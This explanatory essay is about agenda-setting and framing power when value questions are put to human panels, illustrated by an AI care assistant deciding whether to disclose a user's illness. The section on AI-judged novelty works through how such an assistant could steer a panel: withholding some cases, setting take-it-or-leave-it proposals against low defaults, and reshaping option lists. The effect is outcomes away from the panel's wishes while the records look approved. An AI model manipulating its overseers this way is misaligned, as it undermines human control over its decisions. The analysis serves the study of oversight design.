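# Agenda-Setting and Framing Power over Value Questions Put to Human Deciders

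## How a value question reaches the people who decide it

Agenda-setting power is the ability to change an outcome by choosing which questions and options people vote on, and in what order. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how someone presents a question, not by what is at stake. Political scientists and psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly in legislatures, elections and opinion surveys. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence because one proposal is to have AI systems stop and ask people when they face moral questions their designers did not foresee.

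There are good reasons for the proposal. Nobody can write rules for every case, and a rule that seemed sensible may give a bad answer in an unforeseen situation. Designers may also doubt that the choice is theirs. Reasonable people disagree about what to do when privacy conflicts with safety, and an engineering team has no special standing to decide for those who will live with the result.

A referral passes a value question to people instead of settling it by an existing rule. A decider is a person who settles the question, alone or as a member of a group. The questioner, who may be an official, a developer or the AI system itself, selects, words and presents the question. Only the deciders vote, but they vote on the question as the questioner presents it, and they often know nothing else about the case. The questioner can therefore have more influence over the result than any single decider.

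### The care assistant

Suppose an AI care assistant works in the home of a man who lives alone. It reminds him about his pills, orders his shopping and talks with him in the evenings. Over several weeks it picks up signs that he has an illness that is getting worse. He admits this and asks the assistant to tell nobody. He is of sound mind, and the designers wrote no rule for the situation. Should the assistant keep the confidence, tell his doctor or tell his family? The company behind the assistant refers the question to a panel.

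Researchers have already put similar cases to people. In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016), the philosophers Draper and Sorell describe 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 participants who were either older people or carers. The groups were part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to build a robot companion for older people living alone. In one scenario, Marie, who has leg ulcers, tells her nurse that she is moving about more, but she is ignoring the robot's prompts to get up. In another, Louis falls about once a week and does not want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law. Draper and Sorell discussed a case even closer to the care assistant's problem in an earlier project report, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (2014). They considered whether a robot should alert someone when its user skips medication, and thought that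 the risk of harm might outweigh the loss of privacy.

The researchers had already worked out six values for such a robot (autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness) and had argued that autonomy should come first when these conflict. They asked users because they wanted to know whether people who had never seen the list would agree. They wrote scenarios in which the values conflicted, gave the facilitators a common guide with prompts, and coded the transcripts partly by looking for the six values, while leaving room for participants to raise others. Even in this careful study, the researchers had to make many decisions before anyone answered.

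### What the questioner controls at each stage

A referral begins when someone, or some piece of software, marks a situation as a moral question, which may never happen. The care assistant could file the man's remarks under health monitoring, where an existing rule requires it to send the clinic a weekly summary, and nobody would learn that there had been anything to decide. Whoever determined which situations count as open questions controls this step. That person was probably a developer, who probably made the choice long before the man fell ill.

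The next choice is whether to ask. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, already make this choice. Spring (2026), which publishes tools for programmers, describes one in which the agent determines that it needs input, writes the question and supplies two to four options. The documentation for a similar tool, OpenClaw's *ask user*, reserves it for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user", but leaves the agent to judge which decisions those are. OpenClaw also withholds the tool from subagents, which do parts of a job for a main agent, so a subagent reading the man's health log could not put the question to a person itself. These tools serve much more ordinary purposes than moral arbitration, but they too let an agent decide which questions reach a person. Whoever decides to ask may also choose whom to ask, and a panel of doctors might well answer differently from a panel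 of patients.

The questioner then draws up the options. A list of "keep the confidence", "tell the doctor" and "tell the family" omits giving the man a week to tell his doctor himself. Deciders can add that option only if the form lets them. Cognipeer's *ask user* documents agent software in which the developer can switch off free-text answers, so that the program rejects any reply not on the list. The questioner also sets the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody asks or if the panel rejects the proposal. Without a panel vote to the contrary, one assistant might stay silent and another might call the doctor. Draper and Sorell discuss an intermediate arrangement for falls, in which the user can adjust, within narrow limits, how soon the robot raises an alarm but cannot turn the alarm off.

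With three options, someone also has to choose a voting procedure. The panel could vote on all three at once, or on two of them first and then on the winner against the third. If one majority prefers telling the doctor to telling the family, another prefers telling the family to silence, and another prefers silence to telling the doctor, the order of the votes can decide the result. The questioner could also split the question in two, asking first whether the assistant may ever break a confidence and then whom it should tell. A panel member who would accept the assistant discreetly telling the doctor, but dreads it calling the man's children, would have to answer the first question without knowing which of these a "yes" will lead to.

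Wording is the questioner's most familiar tool. "Should the assistant betray the man's trust?" and "Should the assistant get the man medical help?" may both be questions about the same telephone call. Real questionnaires contain loaded phrases too. Robohub, a robotics website, published a survey in which respondents had to indicate how far a care robot could violate the privacy and autonomy of a user called Annie in the interest of her well-being. "Violate" counts against the robot and "in the interest of her well-being" counts in its favour, so the overall slant is hard to guess. Experiments are needed to measure how large such effects are.

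Background material can influence a decision as much as the wording of the question, because deciders who have never met the person concerned depend on the file. In Louis's scenario, Draper and Sorell wrote that he had recently lain on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and that his daughters-in-law then took turns to sit with him. They also wrote that he can usually get up with the robot's help. Leaving out either detail would change how the case reads, even though every remaining sentence would still be accurate.

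Finally, somebody has to turn the answer into an instruction. If the panel votes to tell the doctor, it may be unclear whether that covers other users with other illnesses, or whether it still holds if the doctor is also the man's brother-in-law. Several members may have written "only if his life is in danger", and the questioner must decide whether to count them with the majority. The reasons can also get lost. In OpenClaw's web interface, for example, the question panel closes after the reply and the chat keeps only a short summary of the answer.

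### Same facts, or different considerations

Two kinds of change in presentation call for different judgments. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates equivalency framing from emphasis framing. In equivalency framing, the wordings are logically equivalent, as when an economy is described as having 5% unemployment or 95% employment. In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses one relevant consideration over another, for example by treating a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or public safety.

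Both can occur in the care assistant's case. Suppose ten in every hundred people who leave this illness untreated for a month end up in hospital. The questioner can mention the ten who do or the ninety who do not, and a decider can work out one figure from the other. But a decider who is told only "he asked for secrecy" cannot work out "he could die of this". These are separate facts that support different answers.

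Nothing relevant changes between the ten and the ninety wordings, so a decider whose answer changes with them violates what Druckman calls preference invariance. This is the standard that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how someone elicits them. By contrast, a decider who moves towards disclosure after hearing about the risk of death may be responding to a good reason. Any complaint in that case would be that the questioner mentioned the risk and left out the promise.

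The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, points out that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent wordings can itself carry information. A panel that reads "ninety stay out of hospital" may infer that the questioner thinks the danger is small, which is a reasonable inference if the questioner is a medical expert. So a wording is not neutral just because it is logically equivalent to the alternatives.

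### Three accounts of power over the agenda

Political scientists worked through much of this in the middle of the twentieth century, with cities and parties in mind. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts and can act on only a few. He thought the choice of those few mattered most, because "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." He observed that denying a conflict an arena can be enough to stop it from growing. He also held that outcomes change when the line dividing the two sides moves. If the care panel is asked whether the man may keep his secret, it divides over how far to trust him with his own life. If it is asked whether the doctor or the family should hear first, it divides over professionals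 and relatives, and the same people form different majorities.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used a related idea to criticize how Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven. Dahl had looked at who got their way in important decisions. The commentary *Lukes on power* (2010) describes this as the view that the powerful person is the one who prevails in the decision-making process. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that Dahl had seen only one face of power. The other belongs to people who sustain values and procedures that keep certain issues from coming up at all. For example, a New Haven commission, the CAC, never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign of weakness, but they said it might equally mean that the mayor never dared to propose anything the commission would dislike. They added that people who dominate in this way may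 not know it if nobody has ever seriously challenged them. A developer who never thought of the man's secret as a moral question would fit that description, even without any bad intent.

A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making". It is hard to find evidence about a decision that nobody took, and Dahl had insisted on a test against concrete cases. Nondecision-making may be easier to study in an AI system than in a city, because the developer can log the questions the system flagged and then dropped. Such a log would still miss the questions it never flagged.

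The 1963 article also defines power more narrowly, in a way that fits this subject awkwardly. Power under this definition requires a conflict of values, a threat, and someone who understands the threat and gives way. The article classes manipulation as a kind of force instead, because the person being manipulated has no choice to make. A panel that does not know an option is missing can neither accept nor refuse the omission, so a hidden edit to the options looks more like manipulation than power. "Agenda-setting power" in its usual broad sense, however, covers both open and hidden control.

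Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Both earlier accounts assume that people have grievances, which they either voice or fail to get heard. Lukes argued that power can also shape people's perceptions and preferences so that no grievance forms. If care assistants have spent years telling their users that sensible people share their health data, a panel of those users might sincerely vote for disclosure, even on a fair ballot that lists every option. This is the most contested of the three accounts, because an observer who sees only agreement has trouble telling shaped consent from ordinary consent. It matters here partly because of an argument the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes in *User manipulation*, that an AI system trying to get something from its users has a default incentive to manipulate them.

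### Informing and steering

Deciders need help from the questioner, because a panel that knows nothing about the man's illness, or about what his doctor could do for him, can only guess. The questioner informs the deciders by giving them what they would want to know in order to answer by their own standards. Choosing a presentation because of the answer it will produce is steering them.

The same sentence can inform the panel or sway it. Suppose the file mentions that the man's wife died in hospital of the same disease. If that explains why he wants no doctor, the panel ought to know it. But a questioner who favours secrecy might also include it to make the panel feel sorry for him, and leave out that his daughter telephones every day. Checking whether each sentence is true would not catch this.

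Druckman collects three standards for calling an influence manipulative: it rests on incorrect or biased information, it produces preferences that the best available information would not have produced, or it leads people to act against their own interests. He concedes that each depends on knowing what people would have preferred under other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly. The standards are even harder to apply to value questions, because there may be no agreed right answer against which to measure the panel's drift. Draper and Sorell focus on method. They hold that persuasion engages a person's reason, while wearing someone down by repetition may count as coercion even when reasons are given. A questioner who resubmitted the disclosure proposal every week until a tired panel said yes would fail this test, even if the wording were fair.

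A rough way to test for steering is to have the questioner show the panel the other wordings and the omitted facts, and explain the choice among them. If the panel changes its answer as a result, the questioner was steering it, intentionally or not. The test will miss some cases, since a first impression can persist after it is corrected, and it doesn't address preferences that somebody shaped years earlier.

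The questioner cannot avoid framing the question. One option has to come first on the page, and each has to be worded somehow, whether as "tell his doctor" or "report him to his doctor". If the questioner gives no background, the panel will imagine the man for themselves, probably as older or more confused than he is. This does not justify leaving the matter to the designers, because their rule would carry their own framing with no panel to question it. An empty box under the words "What should the assistant do?" does not remove the questioner's influence either, since the wording assumes that the assistant should do something and the questioner still has to sort the replies.

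## Choosing whether to ask and what happens if the answer is no

A questioner who words everything fairly can still decide not to ask, or can offer the deciders a single proposal to accept or reject. Both choices depend on the default outcome, which is what happens if the deciders approve nothing. A questioner who knows the default and roughly what the deciders want can work out beforehand whether to hold a vote and how much to ask for.

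*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models take-it-or-leave-it proposals for local public budgets. Its typical questioner, called the agenda setter, is a school superintendent who draws up a budget and submits it to a referendum. The superintendent wants to spend more than most voters do, perhaps sincerely believing that the schools need it. Voters cannot put their own budget on the ballot. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, call this a Hobson's choice, for instance between overcrowded hospitals and a new bond measure.

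### One proposal, yes or no

Suppose the care assistant's panel sets a general policy for cases in which a user of sound mind asks the assistant to keep an illness secret. The policy is the number of such cases, out of every 100, in which the assistant should tell the doctor anyway. A policy of 10 might cover only emergencies, and a policy of 90 would leave hardly any secrets. Each panel member has an ideal number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it, equally in both directions. The median of the members' ideals is *m*. The default policy, *q*, is below *m*, and the questioner's preferred policy, *s*, is above *m*.

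The questioner proposes some number *p* above *q*. A member votes yes if *p* is at least as close to their ideal as *q* is. That is true of everyone whose ideal is at or above the halfway point, (*p* + *q*)/2. If the median member is in this group, so is at least half the panel, and the proposal passes. The condition for passing is therefore

(*p* + *q*)/2 ≤ *m*, which is the same as *p* ≤ 2*m* − *q*.

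If *s* is no larger than 2*m* − *q*, the questioner proposes *s* and gets it. Otherwise the best proposal the decider will accept is 2*m* − *q*.

Suppose the median member prefers *m* = 40 and the questioner prefers *s* = 90. With a default of 10, the highest number that can pass is 2 × 40 − 10 = 70. The median member is indifferent between 10 and 70, since both are 30 points from 40. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, though a careful questioner might propose 69. With a default of 30, the highest number that can pass is 50. If members could propose their own numbers, 40 would win in both cases, because a majority prefers it to any other number.

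A bad default helps the questioner because the panel has to choose between 70 and 10, and 70 can win even if it isn't what most members want. Each one-point drop in the default raises the highest proposal that will pass by one point, until the questioner reaches *s*. Members who wanted a lot of disclosure are pleased with the result, but the median member is no better off than if nobody had asked.

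Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them, since otherwise a "no" means no money at all. Similarly, the panel ends up closer to its median if the assistant has standing permission to disclose in 30 cases than if it has permission for only 10. A rule that the assistant may never disclose without the panel's approval sets the default at 0 and lets a proposal of 80 pass, even though the rule sounds cautious. Romer and Rosenthal had a similar worry about bills then before Congress that would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero every five years. Overworked committees might have had to choose between the agency's figure and nothing.

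The formula depends on the symmetry assumption. If members mind excessive disclosure twice as much as insufficient disclosure, a default 30 points below the median member's ideal gets the questioner only 15 points above it, or 55 instead of 70. With less regular preferences, the median voter may not be the decisive one. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of three voters and a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, the voter whose consent the department needs changes four times as the old bridge's quality improves. Even without symmetry, lowering a default that is already below the median ideal never reduces the budget the setter can get approved, as long as each voter has one ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level.

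Their model also assumes that the law fixes the default and that voters know what it is. A care panel may have to rely on the questioner to tell it the default. Suppose the assistant would disclose in 30 cases after a rejection, but the panel believes it would disclose in only 10. The panel will then accept a proposal to disclose in 70 cases, when it would have accepted at most 50 had it known the true default. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses voting when only the setter knows the default for certain. Voters may then infer something about the default from the proposal, and the setter takes this into account when choosing what to propose.

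### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal found an unusually good test of the setter model in Oregon. State law let each school district raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 tax base and increased by 6% a year. Anything above that needed the voters' approval every year. Districts had differed widely in 1916, so these default amounts did too, and many were zero. If districts spent what the median voter wanted, the 1916 figure should have made no difference. The setter model predicted higher spending where the default was low.

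Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted in 1971 on the next year's budget. They estimated how the proposals varied with the default after allowing for family income, pupils per family and how much tax a household would pay for each extra dollar of spending. They found a break at a default of about $211 per pupil, which they interpreted as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts just below the break proposed budgets an estimated 14.3% higher than districts just above it, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 4% to 25%. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had closed schools for months in a few districts.

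Above the break, the data fit the simple model badly. Proposals there rose by about 1.8% for every 10% increase in the default, whereas the formula predicts a fall. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had by then extended the model to uncertain turnout, and the extended version allows either direction. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that the threat of closed schools makes voters approve more money, but much weaker evidence that each point off the default adds a point to the proposal. The superintendents also did not know their voters' limits, since 42 of the 111 first proposals failed and a fully informed setter would never lose.

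Voters also misjudged the default. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, but the estimates suggest that voters acted as if this money did not exist and so underestimated how much money the schools would have after a "no" vote. By Ladha and colleagues' calculation, overlooking the aid raised proposals by roughly 30% directly, and in many districts by another 14% because it made the default look too low to keep the schools open.

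Later work supports the part about defaults better than the part about state aid. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996), which covers Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986, found that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. It also found that they used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley likewise found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones came closer to what the median voter wanted. The assumption that the questioner wants as much as possible therefore needs to be checked in each setting.

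Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from a change in the law. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that allowed a district to spend at least as many dollars as the year before, even if its voters said no. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the default as a threat. The 1971 study could only compare different districts at one moment, so it may have missed other differences between them. The reform changed the default without changing who had the power to propose.

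### Asking again after a "no"

Oregon districts could resubmit a rejected budget. Of the 42 districts whose budgets first failed in 1971, 25 succeeded on the second vote, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. They trimmed very little. On the second ballot, 16 left the proposal unchanged, three raised it and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout grew among people who wanted the schools open, and that some opponents changed their minds as closure came nearer. Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) reported a different account from an Oregon official, given when voters approved only 15 of 105 levies in May 1984. She said that residents tended to vote no the first time and force districts to trim.

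In theory, a second proposal after a refusal can help either side. Deciders who expect a better offer can reject one they would otherwise accept. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) shows that a proposer with two attempts never does worse than with one, though for some distributions of preferences the voters' foresight eliminates the gain. According to *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022), a proposer with unlimited attempts can do worse than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the proposer starts high and lowers the proposal after each refusal, a patient decider waits and usually gets something close to their ideal.

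Ali, Kartik and Kleiner also found a way for the proposer to avoid this, which they call leapfrogging. Their example, put on the disclosure scale, has a default of 0 and a questioner who wants 100. The questioner doesn't know whether the median member's ideal is 40 or 60, but thinks 60 much more likely. The questioner first proposes slightly less than 20. A panel with a median of 40 accepts, because the offer is closer to its ideal than 0 and it expects nothing better later. A panel with a median of 60 refuses, which reveals its median. The questioner then insists on 100, and the panel accepts because 100 is closer to 60 than 0 is. Both leapfrogging and the steady retreat are consistent with everyone acting rationally, so the result depends partly on what the two sides expect of each other.

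These models keep the original default in place until someone accepts a proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each accepted proposal instead becomes the new default, and policies differ in enough respects, a repeat proposer can get their favourite outcome whatever the first default was.

### Never asking

So far the default has been lower than the panel wanted. Now suppose the assistant already discloses in 60 cases out of 100, while the median member still wants 40 and the questioner still wants 90. No proposal above 60 can pass, so a vote could only lower the rate, and the questioner does best by not asking. The policy stays at 60, although a majority would prefer anything between 20 and 60.

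Political scientists use the term gatekeeping for the power to keep an issue from coming to a vote. *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, a paper on how issues reach an agenda, starts from the premise that people would like to avoid a vote on any issue where the position they dislike would win. Most people can do little to prevent such a vote, but a gatekeeper can block it. The classic examples are the committees of the US Congress, which for most of its history could kill a bill by not reporting it to the full chamber.

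Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, stress that this is a power to block and little more. Citing a 1983 analysis by Denzau and Mackay, they point out that if a committee sends a bill to the floor, other members may amend it into something the committee likes less than the existing law. A committee that foresees this keeps the bill back, even if it wants some change. Suppose a more moderate questioner has an ideal of 55 and the default is 65. Both the questioner and the median member want less disclosure. But if the panel can amend the proposal, it will choose 40, which is 15 points from the questioner's ideal, while the default is only ten points away. So the questioner never asks, and the panel never makes a reduction to 55 that both would have welcomed.

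The right to amend therefore has mixed effects. It lowers the result from 70 to 40 when the default is 10 and the questioner wants 90, and the questioner still gains by asking. But it gives the questioner a reason not to ask when the default suits the questioner better than the median would.

Forcing a question onto the agenda may not be enough either. Members of the House of Representatives can take a bill away from a committee if 218 of them sign a petition, yet Shepsle and Weingast note that such bills almost never became law. They attribute this to the committee's power after the vote, when its members usually negotiated the final text with the Senate and could let a bill they opposed fail. Whoever turns a panel's answer into an instruction for the care assistant could have similar power. If the panel forced a vote and chose 40, that person could declare the answer too vague to apply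 and leave the setting at 60.

Gatekeeping is as hard to observe as the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described. A question held back leaves only an unchanged policy, whereas an Oregon referendum left a proposal, a vote count and sometimes a closed school. Vote counts can also mislead. Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that a majority party might greatly change what a legislature does overall by keeping some issues from reaching a vote, even if it could not move the result of any single vote away from the median.

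### When the AI judges which cases are new

An AI system that asks humans only about cases it considers novel is a gatekeeper. Its existing rules are the default, and it applies them without asking anyone when it classifies a case as routine. If it also writes the proposals they decide on, as some current agent software does when it puts questions to users, it is a setter too.

Suppose the care assistant handles three equally common types of case, and its existing rules lead it to disclose in 10, 30 and 60 of every 100 cases, respectively. The panel's median is 40 for each type, and the assistant behaves as if its target were 90. It refers the first two types to the panel as novel and treats the third as routine. The table gives the disclosure rate under different procedures.

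| Existing rule | Assistant chooses what to refer; panel votes yes or no | Assistant chooses what to refer; panel can amend | Assistant must refer everything; panel can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 47 | 40 |

Under the first procedure, the assistant started at an average of 33 and finished at 60, further from the panel's median than before. Its records would still look excellent, because it asked twice and the panel agreed both times. A duty to refer everything would change nothing if the panel could still only say yes or no, because for the third type the assistant could propose 65, lose the vote and stay at 60. In this example, the duty to refer helps only if the panel can also amend proposals.

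This bias can come from training alone, without any motive on the assistant's part. Its developers may have regarded calling a doctor as an ordinary safety measure and keeping quiet about an illness as the ethically difficult choice. A system trained on their examples could then flag silence as a moral question and treat disclosure as routine, with the same results. There is no agreed measure of novelty for checking a single classification, so the bias would show up only when someone audits many unreferred cases and compares them with many referred ones.

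A low referral rate is not suspicious in itself, because panels have limited time and a man whose condition is getting worse may not be able to wait for a vote. A one-sided pattern in what the assistant leaves out is more informative, for instance if it regularly asks for permission to disclose more but never asks whether it should disclose less.

An AI system might also come closer to the fully informed setter of the 1978 model than any superintendent did. The Oregon officials lost more than a third of their first votes and hardly adjusted their proposals afterwards. A system with records of thousands of panel decisions could estimate the limit of what a majority will approve much more accurately, and propose exactly that.

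## Choosing the options people may pick from

Oregon's superintendents gave voters one budget to accept or reject. A panel that chooses from several options has more freedom, but somebody still writes the list. Adding an option, removing one, or listing one twice can change the winner even if no decider changes their mind.

The direction of the change depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, each decider names one option and the option with the most votes wins. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every decider's ranking and adds them up. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one, and last place none.

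### An extra option that nobody prefers

Five deciders vote on whether the care assistant should keep the man's secret or tell his doctor, and "keep" wins 3 to 2. The questioner then adds "tell the family" as an option and asks them to rank all three.

| Option | Points from the three who rank keep > doctor > family | Points from the two who rank doctor > family > keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
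| Keep | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Doctor | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Family | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Doctor" now wins, although three of the five still prefer keeping the secret to telling the doctor. All five think telling the family is worse than telling the doctor. The two deciders who favour the doctor rank this hopeless option in the middle, so their ballots now place "keep" two steps below "doctor" instead of one. The other three rank it last, so their ballots still place "keep" only one step above "doctor". The Borda count treats the wider gap as stronger support for "doctor", even though those two deciders may feel no more strongly than before.

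A questioner who favours secrecy can do the same thing. Suppose the list also includes "keep the secret and delete the notes", which every decider ranks just below "keep". With four options and points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, "keep" gets 11 points and "doctor" gets 9.

### Splitting the vote

Adding another form of disclosure helped disclosure under the Borda count, but it can hurt it under plurality voting. On a panel of seven, "disclose" beats "keep" by 4 to 3. The questioner then replaces "disclose" with two more specific options, "tell the doctor" and "tell the family". The four who favour disclosure split two and two, so "keep" wins with three votes, although those four prefer either kind of disclosure to "keep". "Keep" wins outright only because the four split evenly. If three of them had chosen "tell the doctor", it would have tied with "keep".

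In both examples, "tell the doctor" and "tell the family" are clones, meaning that every decider ranks the two next to each other. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that voting rules should satisfy independence of clones, which means that adding or removing a clone never changes the chances of any option outside the group of clones. Plurality voting and the Borda count both lack this property.

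*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), a study of how to rank AI agents, notes that Tideman's own rule, Ranked Pairs, has the property. The Schulze method and instant-runoff voting have it too. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those deciders' next choices. On the panel of seven, one form of disclosure drops out, its two votes go to the other, and disclosure wins 4 to 3. Ranked Pairs compares the options two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, gives priority to the larger ones. On the panel of five, "keep" beats each of the others 3 to 2, so it wins whether or not "family" is on the list.

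This protection is narrow. If even one decider prefers telling the doctor to keeping the secret, but prefers keeping the secret to telling the family, the two kinds of disclosure are no longer clones. A majority cycle can also let a questioner change the result by removing an option, under any rule that follows the majority when only two options remain. In the care panel's cycle, "doctor" beats "family", "family" beats silence and silence beats "doctor", so whichever option the rule picks, another beats it. If the rule picks "doctor", striking "family" from the list would have led to silence instead.

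### Working out which options to add or remove

In 1992 the computer scientists Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is to rig an election by changing which candidates run. In their model, a "chair" knows every voter's ranking and wants one candidate to be the sole winner. The chair may add candidates from a pool of possible spoilers or disqualify up to a fixed number. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) sets out their results and adds the case of a chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning.

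| Voting rule and change to the list | Making an option win | Stopping an option from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, adding options | Resistant | Resistant |
| Plurality, removing options | Resistant | Resistant |
| Condorcet, adding options | Immune | Vulnerable |
| Condorcet, removing options | Vulnerable | Immune |

"Immune" means the chair can never succeed. "Vulnerable" means a computer can quickly find a way for the chair to succeed whenever one exists. "Resistant" means the chair can sometimes succeed, but determining whether success is possible is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

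Under Condorcet voting, an option wins only if it beats every other option head to head. Adding an option gives the existing ones another opponent to beat, so it can stop the current winner from winning but can't make one of the existing losers win. Removing an option can only help those that remain, since they have one fewer opponent to beat.

Resistance does little to protect a care panel, because it describes how fast the computation needed to control an election grows as the election gets larger. A questioner with ten possible extra options has 1,024 combinations to check, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. *Elections with Few Voters* also found that controlling the list of candidates can be easy when only a few people vote. The 1992 analysis assumes the chair already knows the voters' rankings, so a small panel is safer if the questioner cannot predict them.

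### The missing answer in the Moral Machine

The best-known dispute about a missing option concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. Its website showed users pairs of unavoidable accidents and asked which one the car should choose. The accidents differed in up to nine respects, such as the number of victims and their age, gender and social status, and the researchers estimated how much each affected whom people spared. On average, users spared the young over the old, women over men and people of high status over people of low status, but they had no way to answer that the car should ignore age, gender and status.

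*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether that omission mattered. Its main study randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and the UK to one of two surveys, each with separate questions about eight features. One survey offered two answers to each question, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other added a third answer, to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of people given two answers chose to save women, while 97.9% of those given three chose equal treatment.

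Because surveys were assigned at random, the difference comes from the list of options and not from the people. The 87.7% still shows which way people lean when they have to choose. But it counts a very weak preference the same as a strong one, so it would be a mistake to read it as public demand for cars that favour women.

The third answer was also attractive because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare the law-abiding. In a further study of 993 participants, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives over one that also considered personal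 features.

In the same issue of *Nature*, the Moral Machine researchers accepted that their users had no way to ask for equality explicitly (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*). But they argued that users who thought age should not count could have ignored it in every choice, and that if millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference about age. They also argued that "treat equally" was a flattering description of a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's second study described equality less favourably, and support for it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions. That study also used a different kind of sample, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

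The reply included previously unpublished data from one part of the website. After 13 decisions, users could volunteer to set nine sliders, one for each feature, and the midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. The sliders started at positions estimated from the user's earlier choices, and more than 99% of users moved at least one. Among these 585,531 people, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and status. In the accident scenarios, users had favoured people of high status, so on that feature the explicit option for equality revealed a preference for equal treatment that the forced choices had hidden. On age, users still clearly favoured saving the young when they set the slider.

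Both teams' evidence suggests that people want cars to ignore gender and status. The evidence conflicts on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality, possibly because the sliders allowed an answer that the three-option survey left out, that children should count somewhat more. Survey participants who held that view had to choose between equality and a flat policy of killing the elderly to save children, and may have found equality closer to their view. The samples also differed. The slider users were volunteers from a website, while Bigman and Gray's main study used samples chosen to resemble the two national populations.

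### How AI models learn from comparisons

AI developers collect similar choices when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to learn a reward function, which gives any response a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

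The standard method assumes that the chance of a person choosing response *a* over response *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

Here *r*(*a*) is the score of *a*. If the two scores are equal, *a* has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if *a* scores much higher, the chance is close to 100%. The method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, estimates the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It fits one set of scores to everyone, as though people shared one opinion and disagreed only because of random errors.

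Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the others, on a different scale. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response matches the rate at which people really preferred it. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses in the order of their real win rates.

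The panel of five shows this. "Keep" wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two options, so its average is 60%. "Doctor" wins 40% against "keep" and 100% against "family", so its average is 70%. "Family" averages 20%. These averages are the earlier scores of 6, 7 and 2 points, divided by ten. A reward function trained on comparisons among all three responses ranks "doctor" first, while one trained only on "keep" and "doctor" ranks "keep" first.

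The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the program can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for responses that appear with unequal frequency. A response's score then rises with the chance that people prefer it to one drawn at random from the pool. In the example, "doctor" gets the highest score if "tell the family" makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and "keep" does if it makes up less. A questioner can therefore change the result by changing how often an option appears, without adding or removing any.

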